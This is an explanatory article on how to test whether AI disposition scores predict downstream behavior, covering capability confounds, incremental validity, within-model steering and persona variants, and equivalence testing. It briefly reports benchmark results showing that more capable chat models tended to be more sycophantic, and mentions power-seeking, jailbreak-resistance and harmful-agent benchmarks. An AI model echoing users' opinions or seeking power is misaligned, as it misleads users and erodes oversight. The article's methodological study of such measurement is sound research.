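# Testing whether AI disposition scores predict behavior by changing dispositions inside one model

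## Why is disposition hard to separate from capability across models?

In AI research, a disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as cooperating with others or taking risks. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and researchers estimate it by accuracy on tasks with right answers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls dispositions "propensities". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favors one gender or age group, so its allocations are unfair even though it could have produced better ones.

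More capability either helps on a task or makes no difference, but a disposition can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a very timid model and a reckless one both choose badly.

A disposition score is the result of a test meant to measure a disposition through a questionnaire, a judge's rating or choices in a game. Downstream behavior is what the model does in a later task outside that test, such as working as an agent that takes many steps with software tools. People who run disposition tests mostly care about downstream behavior. But models with different dispositions usually differ in capability too, because developers change size, training data and safety training from one model to the next.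 If the model with the higher cooperation score behaves better in the later task, either difference could be the reason.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing versions of a single model, which they produce in three main ways. A persona prompt describes the character or traits the model should adopt. Activation steering changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes to produce each word) while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds.

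### Cooperation and the prisoner's dilemma

Many tests of cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and a typical version has the following payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

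Defecting earns you more points whatever the other player does. You get 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs have the same ranking, from highest to lowest: lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, lone cooperator. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to defection by defecting later, so cooperating can become the better policy even for a selfish player. Game theorists usually also require that mutual cooperation earn more than taking turns exploiting each other, which holds here because 3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0.

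The share of rounds in which a model cooperates can depend on its skill at the game as well as its disposition. A weak model may misread the payoffs and cooperate by accident, while a stronger one may work out that defection earns more points in a single round and that retaliation matters in a long game. Models from different developers cooperate at different rates, and some of that difference could come from skill. The cooperation rate also doesn't separate motives, since a single defection could come from a wish for more points or a wish to beat the other player. Romero and colleagues define cooperativeness as a preference for joint outcomes and competitiveness as a preference for relative advantage, and treat them as separate constructs, so a model can be high on both or neither.

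### The *Safetywashing* correlations

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the extent to which tests of good conduct also measure capability. Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, on topics such as medical exam questions, school mathematics and commonsense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. That sum, called the first principal component, is each model's capability score. It captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and, in a separate run, 78.3% for 27 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

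Ren and colleagues then correlated each safety benchmark with the capability score, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. A value of 1 means that both measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated .675 with one another on average, and they treated any correlation under .40 as low.

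| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | .89 | .91 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | .82 | .70 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 | .70 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | .79 | .64 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | .33 | .14 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | .29 | −.32 |
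| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −.31 | −.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventures | −.46 | −.54 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −.67 | −.66 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −.88 | −.93 |

Ren and colleagues count around half of the safety benchmarks as closely correlated with capability. The benchmarks with high positive correlations mostly test knowledge or understanding. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can recognize what is wrong, which a model could do well while behaving badly.

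The MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy benchmarks come closer to measuring dispositions. One table in *Safetywashing* groups them as having "low correlations" with capability, although the paper's conclusion describes the sycophancy correlation as significantly negative. A negative correlation is reassuring when deciding whether a benchmark can be "safetywashed", because building a bigger model won't raise the score. But it still makes disposition hard to separate from capability, because a correlation of −.67 is as strong as one of +.67. In this case, the more capable chat models also tended to be more sycophantic.

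The figures also depend on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally does not change markedly with base models, but resistance to human-written jailbreaks goes from −.31 to −.79, and CrowS-Pairs changes sign. (Stephen Fitz, one of the co-authors, later replied with other colleagues by varying personality inside single models.)

### What newer work changes

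Two studies support using a single capability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for the first component, but with only five benchmarks and 19 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects to building the score from principal components because the method has no separate term for error, so quirks of a benchmark's phrasing or answer format end up in the capability score. A latent factor model has a separate term for those quirks.

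No comparable single score has turned up for safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data for safety benchmarks whose scores don't closely track general capability, and finds that many of them barely correlate with one another, except for three jailbreak tests. So "safety" is too broad to treat as a single disposition.

How much a score reflects capability can depend on the scoring rule alone. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model caught with the share of its "unsafe" labels that were correct. F1 correlated .76 with accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU.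 When Wang and colleagues scored the same answers by the share of safe records that the model correctly labeled safe, the correlation fell to .16. The lower correlation doesn't make the second score better, because a model that labels every record safe would get a perfect score.

### What a disposition score adds to a capability score

A disposition score that correlates with capability can still be useful if it improves predictions that already use capability. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use must predict better than information already at hand. Researchers usually predict the behavior from the established measure, then add the new one and see how much more of the variance the two explain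 together.

Write Y for downstream behavior, C for the capability score and D for the disposition score, with r for the correlation between the two in its subscript. Capability alone explains a share r²<sub>YC</sub> of the variance in behavior. Adding disposition raises that share by

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{YD} - r_{YC}\,r_{CD})^2}{1 - r_{CD}^2}$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation that D would have with behavior if capability accounted for all of that correlation. Subtracting it leaves the part that capability does not account for. The denominator is the share of variance in the disposition score that capability does not predict.

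In a hypothetical but realistic case, behavior correlates .60 with capability and .50 with disposition, and the two scores correlate .80 with each other, about as closely as ETHICS and capability did in the chat models. Capability alone explains .60² = .360 of the variance in behavior. If disposition were related to behavior only through its overlap with capability, their correlation would be .60 × .80 = .48, which leaves only .02 of the observed .50. Adding disposition therefore raises explained variance by .02² / (1 − .80²), or about .001, from .360 to .361.

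A disposition score that predicts a quarter of the variance by itself (.50² = .25) therefore adds a tenth of a percentage point. Hunsley and Meyer suggest judging such gains by their square root, which is .03 here. Ideally, they want .30 from a second predictor, and they consider .15 to .20 reasonable for a third. The gain is small mainly because the two scores overlap. If they had correlated .40 instead of .80, with the other two correlations unchanged, the gain would have been 8 percentage points.

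### Too few models, too closely related

A gain of .001 is too small to detect by comparing a few dozen models. It corresponds to a partial correlation (the correlation between behavior and disposition with capability held constant) of about .04. With 26 independent models, a 95% confidence interval around that value would run from roughly −.36 to +.43. By the usual approximation, we would need about 4,500 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

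The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are not independent either. Eight belong to the Qwen1.5 family and five to Llama, and all 26 come from eight developers. Models from the same developer tend to share data and training methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

Wang and colleagues faced both problems. They tested whether three safety scores helped predict success on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, beyond a capability score made from MMLU and the science test GPQA. Capability correlated .60 with success. None of the safety scores detectably improved the prediction, and the largest partial correlation was −.23. But with 18 models, they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about .62, which would raise explained variance from .36 to about .61 in the worked example. They also report that an early result nearly misled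 them. Two of the safety scores had a correlation of −.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +.02 across all 18.

There is also little reason to expect a safety score to predict success at customer service, which Wang and colleagues included to check whether the scores measure something different. They did find one clear association with conduct, a partial correlation of .72 between resistance to jailbreak prompts and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is closer to agreement between two tests of one disposition than to prediction of a new behavior.

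Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether a question's dispositional demands, such as how strongly it encourages a model to answer without knowing, help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Adding these demands to a prediction based on the capabilities each question requires raised AUROC, a measure of how well predictions rank right answers above wrong ones, by an average of .019 across 12 models on benchmarks left out of the fitting. This small improvement shows that disposition matters to success, but because the predictors describe questions rather than models, it doesn't show that a model's disposition score would predict its behavior.

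More data would not fully solve the problem, because a rough capability score causes the opposite error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the link between them. When they controlled for people's imprecise ratings of the heat instead, a correlation of .33 remained, and ice cream sales appeared to help predict deaths beyond the effect of heat. Such false findings become more common as samples grow, because a large sample makes the leftover correlation statistically significant. A capability score built from exam questions is an imprecise measure of skill at agent tasks, so a disposition score could appear to predict behavior because it reflects some of the skill that the capability score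 misses.

### Why a small gain does not mean no effect

Part of the reason is that whichever score enters the regression first gets credit for any variance that capability and disposition both predict. In the worked example, entering disposition first credits it with .250 of the variance and leaves capability a gain of .111. The total is .361 in either order.

A correlation can also be near zero even when a disposition has an effect. If too little and too much of the disposition both lead to failure, as in the choice between gambles, the failures at the two ends can cancel out.

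Measurement error makes disposition even harder to separate from capability. Suppose first that capability alone drives the behavior and disposition is only correlated with capability. With the other two correlations as before, disposition would correlate .48 with behavior, and a few dozen models are too few to distinguish that from .50. Now suppose that disposition alone drives the behavior, that a questionnaire measures it with a reliability of .67 (a third of the variance in its scores is noise), and that capability happens to correlate .98 with true disposition. The .98 is extreme, but these assumptions produce exactly the same observed correlations of .60, .50 and .80. Capability looks like the better predictor only because researchers measured it more precisely, and adding the disposition score to capability still explains only another .001 of the variance in behavior.

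## How does varying disposition inside one model separate the two?

If researchers change a model's disposition but not its capability, capability cannot explain a difference in behavior between two versions of the model. A noisy questionnaire still weakens the correlation between disposition score and behavior, but the effects of disposition that it fails to measure can no longer be mistaken for effects of capability.

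### Building and testing the variants

A within-model design starts with one model and one disposition, such as cooperativeness. Researchers make several variants of the model, each using one manipulation at one strength. With persona prompts, the variants might range from a ruthless negotiator to a devoted teammate. With steering, they might use the same vector at strengths of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The researchers give every variant the disposition test and a capability check made up of tasks with right answers. Then they measure each variant's downstream behavior on separate tasks.

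Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) used much of this design to study risk-taking in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. They wrote eight short personas for the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran 50 agents with each. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81, but a predator attacked more often at the higher locations, and each attack took away 10 points. The agents had to learn the risk from experience. The researchers used the agents' choices to estimate a risk score, which is 1 for an agent that takes the points at face value and lower for a cautious one. They kept three personas, with average scores of .33, .70 and 1.40, and had new agents play alone and then in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result. The solo rounds give a disposition score to compare with later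 behavior in the paired rounds, although the two games are very similar.

The two most cautious of the eight personas made every agent choose location 1 in every round. If Okada and colleagues had written only one cautious persona and one bold one, they might have compared a working agent with one that made the same choice regardless of the game. Testing several strengths of a disposition also shows whether its effect is a curve, as we would expect when a disposition can be too weak or too strong.

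It helps to test variants that raise the disposition and variants that lower it, because damage to a model often has the same effect in both directions, while the effect of a disposition should reverse. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coefficient sets both the strength and the sign of the steering. The researchers choose which layer to steer by a dose-response criterion, based on how the effect changes with strength. In a study of prediction, that choice should depend only on the disposition test, because choosing the setting with the best downstream results would make the score look more predictive than it is.

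The variants also need a control, something like a placebo, because almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that could be chance. For steering, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as the real one, which disturb the model by a similar amount without pushing it in the intended direction.

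Researchers should run the disposition test and the downstream task in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their sycophancy. Within a model, the average correlation between stated intention and behavior was .47 when both tests were in one conversation and −.07 when they were in separate ones. In a shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers become part of the prompt for the next task, so the questionnaire acts as a second manipulation.

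### What a comparison of variants removes

We can write the downstream behavior Y of variant v of model m as a sum:

$$Y_{mv} = a_m + b\,D_{mv} + c\,C_{mv} + S_{mv} + e_{mv}$$

D and C stand for the actual disposition and capability, not the scores. b and c are how much behavior changes when disposition or capability rises by one unit. S is the contribution of side effects other than a change in capability, and e is noise, such as random variation between runs. The constant a<sub>m</sub> covers everything about the model that stays the same in all its variants, such as habits from its training data.

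A constant of this kind can be large. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models the same five personas, including a utilitarian and a Taoist, and had the models judge one another's responses. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the model explained the other 21%. These scores measure disposition rather than downstream behavior, but they show that models still differ when given the same persona.

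If we compare two different models, the difference in their constants remains, and we cannot tell it apart from the effect of disposition. If we subtract one variant of a model from another variant of the same model, the constant cancels:

$$\Delta Y = b\,\Delta D + c\,\Delta C + \Delta S + \Delta e$$

If changing the model's disposition doesn't change its capability, the capability term, ΔC, is zero. If it also has no other side effects, ΔS is zero too, and the change in behavior is b times the change in disposition, plus noise that researchers can reduce by repeating the runs.

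The formula for incremental validity gives the same result. If differences in disposition between variants are unrelated to differences in capability, the correlation r<sub>CD</sub> is 0, and the gain from adding the disposition score is r²<sub>YD</sub>. A disposition score that correlates .50 with behavior then adds 25 percentage points of explained variance, instead of the tenth of a point it added in the earlier example.

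The equation assumes that effects are linear and additive. But cooperativeness might, for example, matter more in a capable model than in a weak one, and then b would differ between models.

Variants also cost much less to make than new models, so researchers can make hundreds. But repeated runs of one variant still count as one variant. Okada and colleagues had 800 agents in their paired game, but each used one of the same three personas.

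### The exclusion restriction

The design therefore depends on two assumptions. The manipulation must leave capability unchanged, and it must affect behavior only through the intended disposition.

Statisticians make a similar assumption when they use instrumental variables to estimate the effect of a treatment they did not assign. Some doctors prescribe a certain drug more readily than others, so researchers can use a doctor's preference as an "instrument" for whether the patient took the drug. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* gives three conditions. The instrument must be associated with the treatment (relevance), share no uncontrolled cause with the outcome (independence) and affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction). If doctors who prefer the drug also monitor their patients more closely, the exclusion restriction fails, because the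 drug's estimated effect would include any effect of the monitoring.

In a within-model design, the manipulation is the instrument, the disposition is the treatment and downstream behavior is the outcome. Independence is easy to satisfy because the researchers decide which variant gets which manipulation. They can check relevance by seeing whether the disposition score changes, if the test measures the disposition well. The exclusion restriction, which requires the manipulation to affect behavior only through the disposition, is harder to establish. *Mixed-effects two-stage residual inclusion methods for individual patient data meta-analysis* explains that researchers can directly test only relevance with data, so they have to defend the exclusion restriction by reasoning about other ways the instrument could affect the outcome.

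A capability check can detect whether a persona changed a model's capability, but not whether it had other side effects that influence behavior. For example, a persona that makes a model cooperative might also make it more talkative or more eager to please, and either could change its behavior while its exam scores stay the same.

Okada and colleagues' personas may have had an effect of this kind. Besides the risk score, the researchers estimated a learning rate, which is how much each outcome changes an agent's view of the danger. It averaged .94 with the cautious persona and .45 with the risky one. Learning from outcomes seems closer to a skill than to a taste for risk, so the personas may have changed skill as well as taste for risk. The estimate could be misleading, though, because an agent that nearly always picks the boldest locations gives little evidence of how it learns.

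### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of psychology discuss the same problem. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) counts X as a cause of Y if intervening on X can change Y while other variables stay fixed. The intervention must not affect Y except through X. The paper argues that interventions on thoughts and feelings are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once.

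Their main example is research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. In some experiments, participants who had resisted eating cookies did worse on a difficult puzzle. But resisting cookies could also make people frustrated or less motivated, so the result does not show that lower self-control was the cause. Psychologists can't easily check what else changed, because they measure these states indirectly through self-reports or behavior.

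Prompts can also be fat-handed, changing more than they are meant to. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) told a model that it was a shopper and varied the price of 40 products. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what it had paid last time and what a competing product cost. Prices do tend to rise together in ordinary data, but these changes confound an experiment meant to change only one price. Human participants bought less as prices rose, while the model's purchases rose and then fell. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that models learn which concepts go together in real text, so an instruction to change one can change others. A persona described as cooperative could therefore take on other traits typical of cooperative characters, such as modesty or naivety.

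Gui and Toubia got better results by telling the model about the experimental design. This is risky in a study of dispositions, because a prompt that reveals which trait the researchers are varying may lead the model to give the answers they seem to expect.

Eronen (2018) adds in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be "soft", meaning that they shift a variable without fixing its value, so other causes still affect it. A cooperative persona is soft because the payoffs and the other player's moves still influence whether the model cooperates. This is one reason to measure each variant's disposition instead of assuming that the persona produced it.

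Eronen also argues that psychologists can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, and that group results do not allow conclusions about individuals. AI researchers, by contrast, can run one model on the same task with and without the manipulation, and nothing in the first run affects the second. Steering also acts on the model's internal activations, which is more direct than giving a person instructions, but a steering vector can still change several things at once.

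Even a manipulation that changed only cooperativeness might not have a single effect. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes HDL and LDL. Raising the total could protect against heart disease if HDL rises, or promote it if LDL rises. Similarly, one variant of a model might cooperate in 80% of rounds because it gives weight to the other player's points, and another might do so because it expects retaliation if it doesn't. Both would have the same score, but only the first would have a reason to cooperate in a task where nobody can retaliate.

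### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers steer a model toward and away from cooperation. Its disposition score is the percentage of rounds in which it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, and its downstream behavior is the percentage of colleagues' requests it completes in a team of software agents. The researchers also steer the model with a random vector of the same length as the cooperation vector.

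| Variant | Cooperation score | Accuracy on capability check | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered away from cooperation | 20 | 78% | 48% |
| Random vector | 50 | 78% | 57% |
| No steering | 50 | 80% | 60% |
| Steered toward cooperation | 80 | 78% | 66% |

Steering away from cooperation lowers the score by 30 points and completed requests by 12 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives a simple estimate of the effect of cooperativeness, .40 points of completed requests per point of score. This is the Wald estimator, which *Instrumental variable approaches for estimating time-varying treatment effects in comparative effectiveness research* describes as the simplest use of an instrument. The estimate is correct only if steering affects behavior through cooperativeness alone.

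But the random vector lowers completed requests by 3 points without changing the cooperation score, and it lowers accuracy by 2 points, as the steering does. If we attribute those 3 points to lost capability, then a loss that lowers accuracy by only 2 points explains a quarter of the 12-point drop in completed requests from steering away from cooperation. Counting only the remaining 9 points lowers the estimate to 9 / 30 = .30.

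Steering toward cooperation raises completed requests by only 6 points, or .20 per point of score, because the capability loss offsets part of the gain. Adding back the 3 points gives .30 again. Without the random vector, the researchers might have concluded that cooperativeness matters twice as much when it falls as when it rises. They could also have compared the two steered variants directly, which gives .30 (18 points of requests over 60 points of score) because the capability loss is equal in both and cancels.

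This correction cannot remove a side effect that reverses when the steering does. Suppose the vector also makes the model more eager to please in one direction and less so in the other, and this accounts for 4 of the 9 points each way. The true effect of cooperativeness is then 5 / 30, or about .17, but every number in the table would be the same.

### Changing behavior and predicting it

Such an experiment can produce two results that people often treat as one. The first is that the manipulation changes behavior, which researchers can show without a disposition score by comparing how the variants behave. The second is that the score predicts behavior. This requires the score to predict behavior that the researchers left out of the fitting, and to do so better than the name and strength of the manipulation do.

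In the invented example, the cooperation score puts the unsteered and two steered variants in the right order, but so does the steering strength. Someone who knew only that the researchers had steered one variant down and another up could have predicted the same order without running the prisoner's dilemma, so those three variants give no evidence that the score is useful.

A score can be more informative than a persona's text when the manipulation has an unexpected effect, as it was for the persona that Okada and colleagues call "averse". According to its text, "the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff" and the agent weighs gains and losses evenly. A reader would probably expect a risk score near 1, but it was .33, lower than that of the persona they call "neutral".

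The test was less informative about the paired game. When agents played alone, pairs with one risky and one averse member chose an average location of 5.21, against 5.80 for pairs with one risky and one neutral member. When they played together, the averages were 5.67 and 5.76. The averages were still in the order the risk scores would predict, but the gap had shrunk from 0.59 to 0.09, which is small enough to be chance.

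To test prediction properly, researchers can first predict behavior from the type and strength of the manipulation, then add the disposition score and see whether the forecasts improve. This is again a test of incremental validity, with the manipulation in place of capability. They should test the forecasts on variants left out of the fitting. If the first prediction gives every variant its own average, it already accounts for the average differences between those variants, so the score can explain only differences between runs of the same variant.

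Several paraphrases of one persona make a good test, since they have the same nominal strength but may produce different dispositions. A harder test is to fit the relationship between score and behavior on persona prompts and steering, then use it to predict the behavior of fine-tuned variants. Knowing the strength of a persona doesn't help predict how a fine-tuned model behaves, so accurate predictions would suggest that the score measures something the methods have in common.

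Without this standard, a questionnaire could pass simply by detecting the persona. A model that has just read that it is cooperative can repeat this when asked, and its answers will correlate with any behavior that the persona also changes. The standard guards against this, though it may seem too strict because people who test a new model normally have no record of a manipulation to compare with the score.

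### Four possible outcomes

| | Behavior changes | Behavior does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Score changes** | The disposition may affect behavior, or the manipulation may change the two separately | The test may detect only the manipulation, or the disposition may not matter in this task |
| **Score does not change** | The test may miss the disposition, or a side effect may change behavior | The manipulation may be too weak |

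A change should count only if it is larger than the change a placebo produces. If both the score and the behavior change by more than that, the result supports a causal effect of the disposition, to the extent that the two assumptions hold. It supports using the score only if the score also predicts behavior better than the manipulation does.

If the score changes but behavior in the downstream task does not, a separate behavioral test can help explain why. If the model calls itself cooperative on a questionnaire but defects as often as before in a prisoner's dilemma, probably only its self-description has changed. If it cooperates more in the game but not in the downstream task, the change in disposition may be real but limited to some situations, or something in the task, such as an explicit instruction, may prevent the disposition from affecting behavior.

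When behavior changes but the score does not, researchers should look at the capability check and the limits of the test. Okada and colleagues' risk score cannot go above 1.5, and their boldest persona already averaged 1.46, so a bolder persona could change an agent's behavior without visibly changing its score.

If neither the score nor the behavior changes, the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the score predicts behavior. The researchers can try a stronger manipulation, but this is more likely to reduce capability.

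## How can a study show that capability stayed the same?

Persona prompts and steering vectors leave a model's weights unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee that its capability stayed the same. A model with the same weights can perform very differently under different prompts. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points.

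### Latent capability and expressed performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. For AI models, we can call the two latent capability and expressed performance. Test accuracy directly measures only expressed performance.

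A prompt or steering vector can lower a model's performance while leaving its knowledge intact. A persona may lead the model to answer without working through the problem, or steering may make it combine correct facts wrongly. The manipulation can also break the answer format. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell sharply when some steering methods were applied to every token (a word or part of a word), because the model printed strings that looked like web addresses.

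The format of a model's answers can greatly affect its score even when the text is readable. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored one model's answers to 1,000 school math problems with two standard filters. Accuracy was 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one, although the answers were identical. The strict filter rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. A persona that only made a model write dollar signs could therefore seem to remove much of its mathematical ability.

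Repeating each task helps to tell a lost ability from an unreliable one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt. If it later solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, it has probably lost the ability to do three of those four. If it solves each of the nine on some attempts but none on every attempt, it can still do the same tasks, but not reliably. Even if the agent never solves a task, it may not have lost the latent capability, because a persona could make it refuse or use the wrong format every time.

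To support a claim about behavior, expressed performance has to stay constant. An agent that makes careless mistakes under a persona will complete fewer of its colleagues' requests, however cooperative it is. Removing the persona may eliminate the mistakes, but the persona was present during the behavior researchers want to explain. Latent capability matters instead when the claim is that a variant is unwilling to do something it could do.

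The downstream task determines which capability losses matter. Formatting errors are harmless if people will read the answers, but they can make an agent fail if its commands go to a software tool. Researchers can score the capability check both with and without strict format requirements to see whether the model gets answers wrong or only formats them badly. They also need to decide whether lower effort is a side effect or, as with low conscientiousness, part of the disposition they are studying.

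### Why a non-significant drop is weak evidence

Finding no statistically significant drop in accuracy doesn't show that capability stayed the same, because a small test will miss most small losses. Suppose a persona lowers a model's accuracy by 1 percentage point on a 1,500-item test, and 10% of its answers switch between right and wrong. A standard significance test would detect the loss only about 23% of the time. With fewer items it would detect the loss even less often, which would make it easier to claim that capability held.

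Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, avoided this mistake when they asked whether steering reduces mathematical accuracy more in compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits. The estimated difference from the uncompressed models was 1.0 points for 8-bit models and 1.7 points for 4-bit models, and neither was significant. They labeled the 8-bit result "Equivalent", with a 90% confidence interval of −2.6 to +0.7 points, and the 4-bit result "Inconclusive", with an interval of −6.7 to +3.3 points.

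Conversely, a very large test can make a trivial loss statistically significant. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared a model with a version that ran part of its computation at lower precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 items, a clearly significant drop. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the result is good enough if a loss of up to 2 points is acceptable, but not if the limit is 1 point.

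### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the loss in capability is too large, and researchers need evidence to reject it. They first choose the largest loss they will tolerate. They then give the model the same items with and without the manipulation and calculate a confidence interval for the change in accuracy. They can say that capability held, within the tolerance, only if the interval excludes losses that large or larger. If the tolerance is 1 point, the lower bound must be above −1. When a gain in capability could also explain the behavior, the upper bound must also be below +1.

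The tolerance should depend on how much of the behavioral effect a capability loss could explain. In the invented steering example, the random vector lowered completed requests by 1.5 points for each point it lowered accuracy. At that rate, a 1-point loss of accuracy could explain 1.5 points of the 12-point drop in completed requests, which may be acceptable. The same loss would not be acceptable if completed requests had fallen by only 2 points.

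Researchers also need to set the tolerance before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick one that the data happen to satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call software tools, tested a tolerance of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known. All five intervals fell inside it, but *PRISM* calls the test exploratory because nobody had established beforehand that 7 points was negligible. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had a numerical tolerance set in advance.

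Using the same items in both conditions makes the test much more precise, because an item that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, adds no noise to the comparison. As Kübler and colleagues show, if there is no true change, the variance of the difference in accuracy is the share of items that change correctness, p, divided by the number of items, N. With an observed change in accuracy of d, the lower bound of the 95% interval is therefore approximately

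$$d - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}$$

Suppose that 10% of 1,500 items change correctness, with 75 going from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, so accuracy is the same in both conditions. The standard error of the difference is √(.10 / 1,500), or 0.82 points, which puts the lower bound 1.6 points below zero. The researchers therefore cannot show that the loss is less than 1 point. If accuracy was around 50%, ignoring the pairing would have put the bound 3.6 points below zero.

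Bringing the expected bound to −1 requires about 3,800 items (.10 × (1.96 / .01)²). Even then, chance would make the observed change negative in about half of such studies, and those studies would fail the test. An 80% chance of success requires about twice as many items.

| Share of items that change correctness | Items for an expected bound of −1 point | Items for an 80% chance of showing a loss under 1 point | Items for an 80% chance of showing a loss under 2 points |
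|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,900 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3,800 | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 7,700 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

These numbers apply only if the manipulation causes no loss. If it lowers the capability score by half a point, a 1-point tolerance leaves half as much room for error, and the researchers need four times as many items.

The share of items that change correctness is hard to guess in advance. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning an unmodified model changed 1.3% of items because of rounding errors, and they treat 10% as typical of models optimized to run faster. For MMLU, Singh found a median of 14% in compressed models and calculated that a 1-point tolerance requires 8,656 items with a 90% interval. That many items gives an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point loss, but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both a 1-point loss and a 1-point gain, which is Singh's aim. Personas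 and steering vectors may change more answers than compression does, so a small pilot study is the best guide.

Researchers who can't test enough items can still report the smallest tolerance their data would meet, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers can apply their own standard. In the example with 1,500 items, the smallest tolerance would be 1.6 points.

### Which capabilities to test

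Two models can have the same accuracy but different skills. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two got different items right. A manipulation could likewise improve one skill and damage another without changing the average accuracy.

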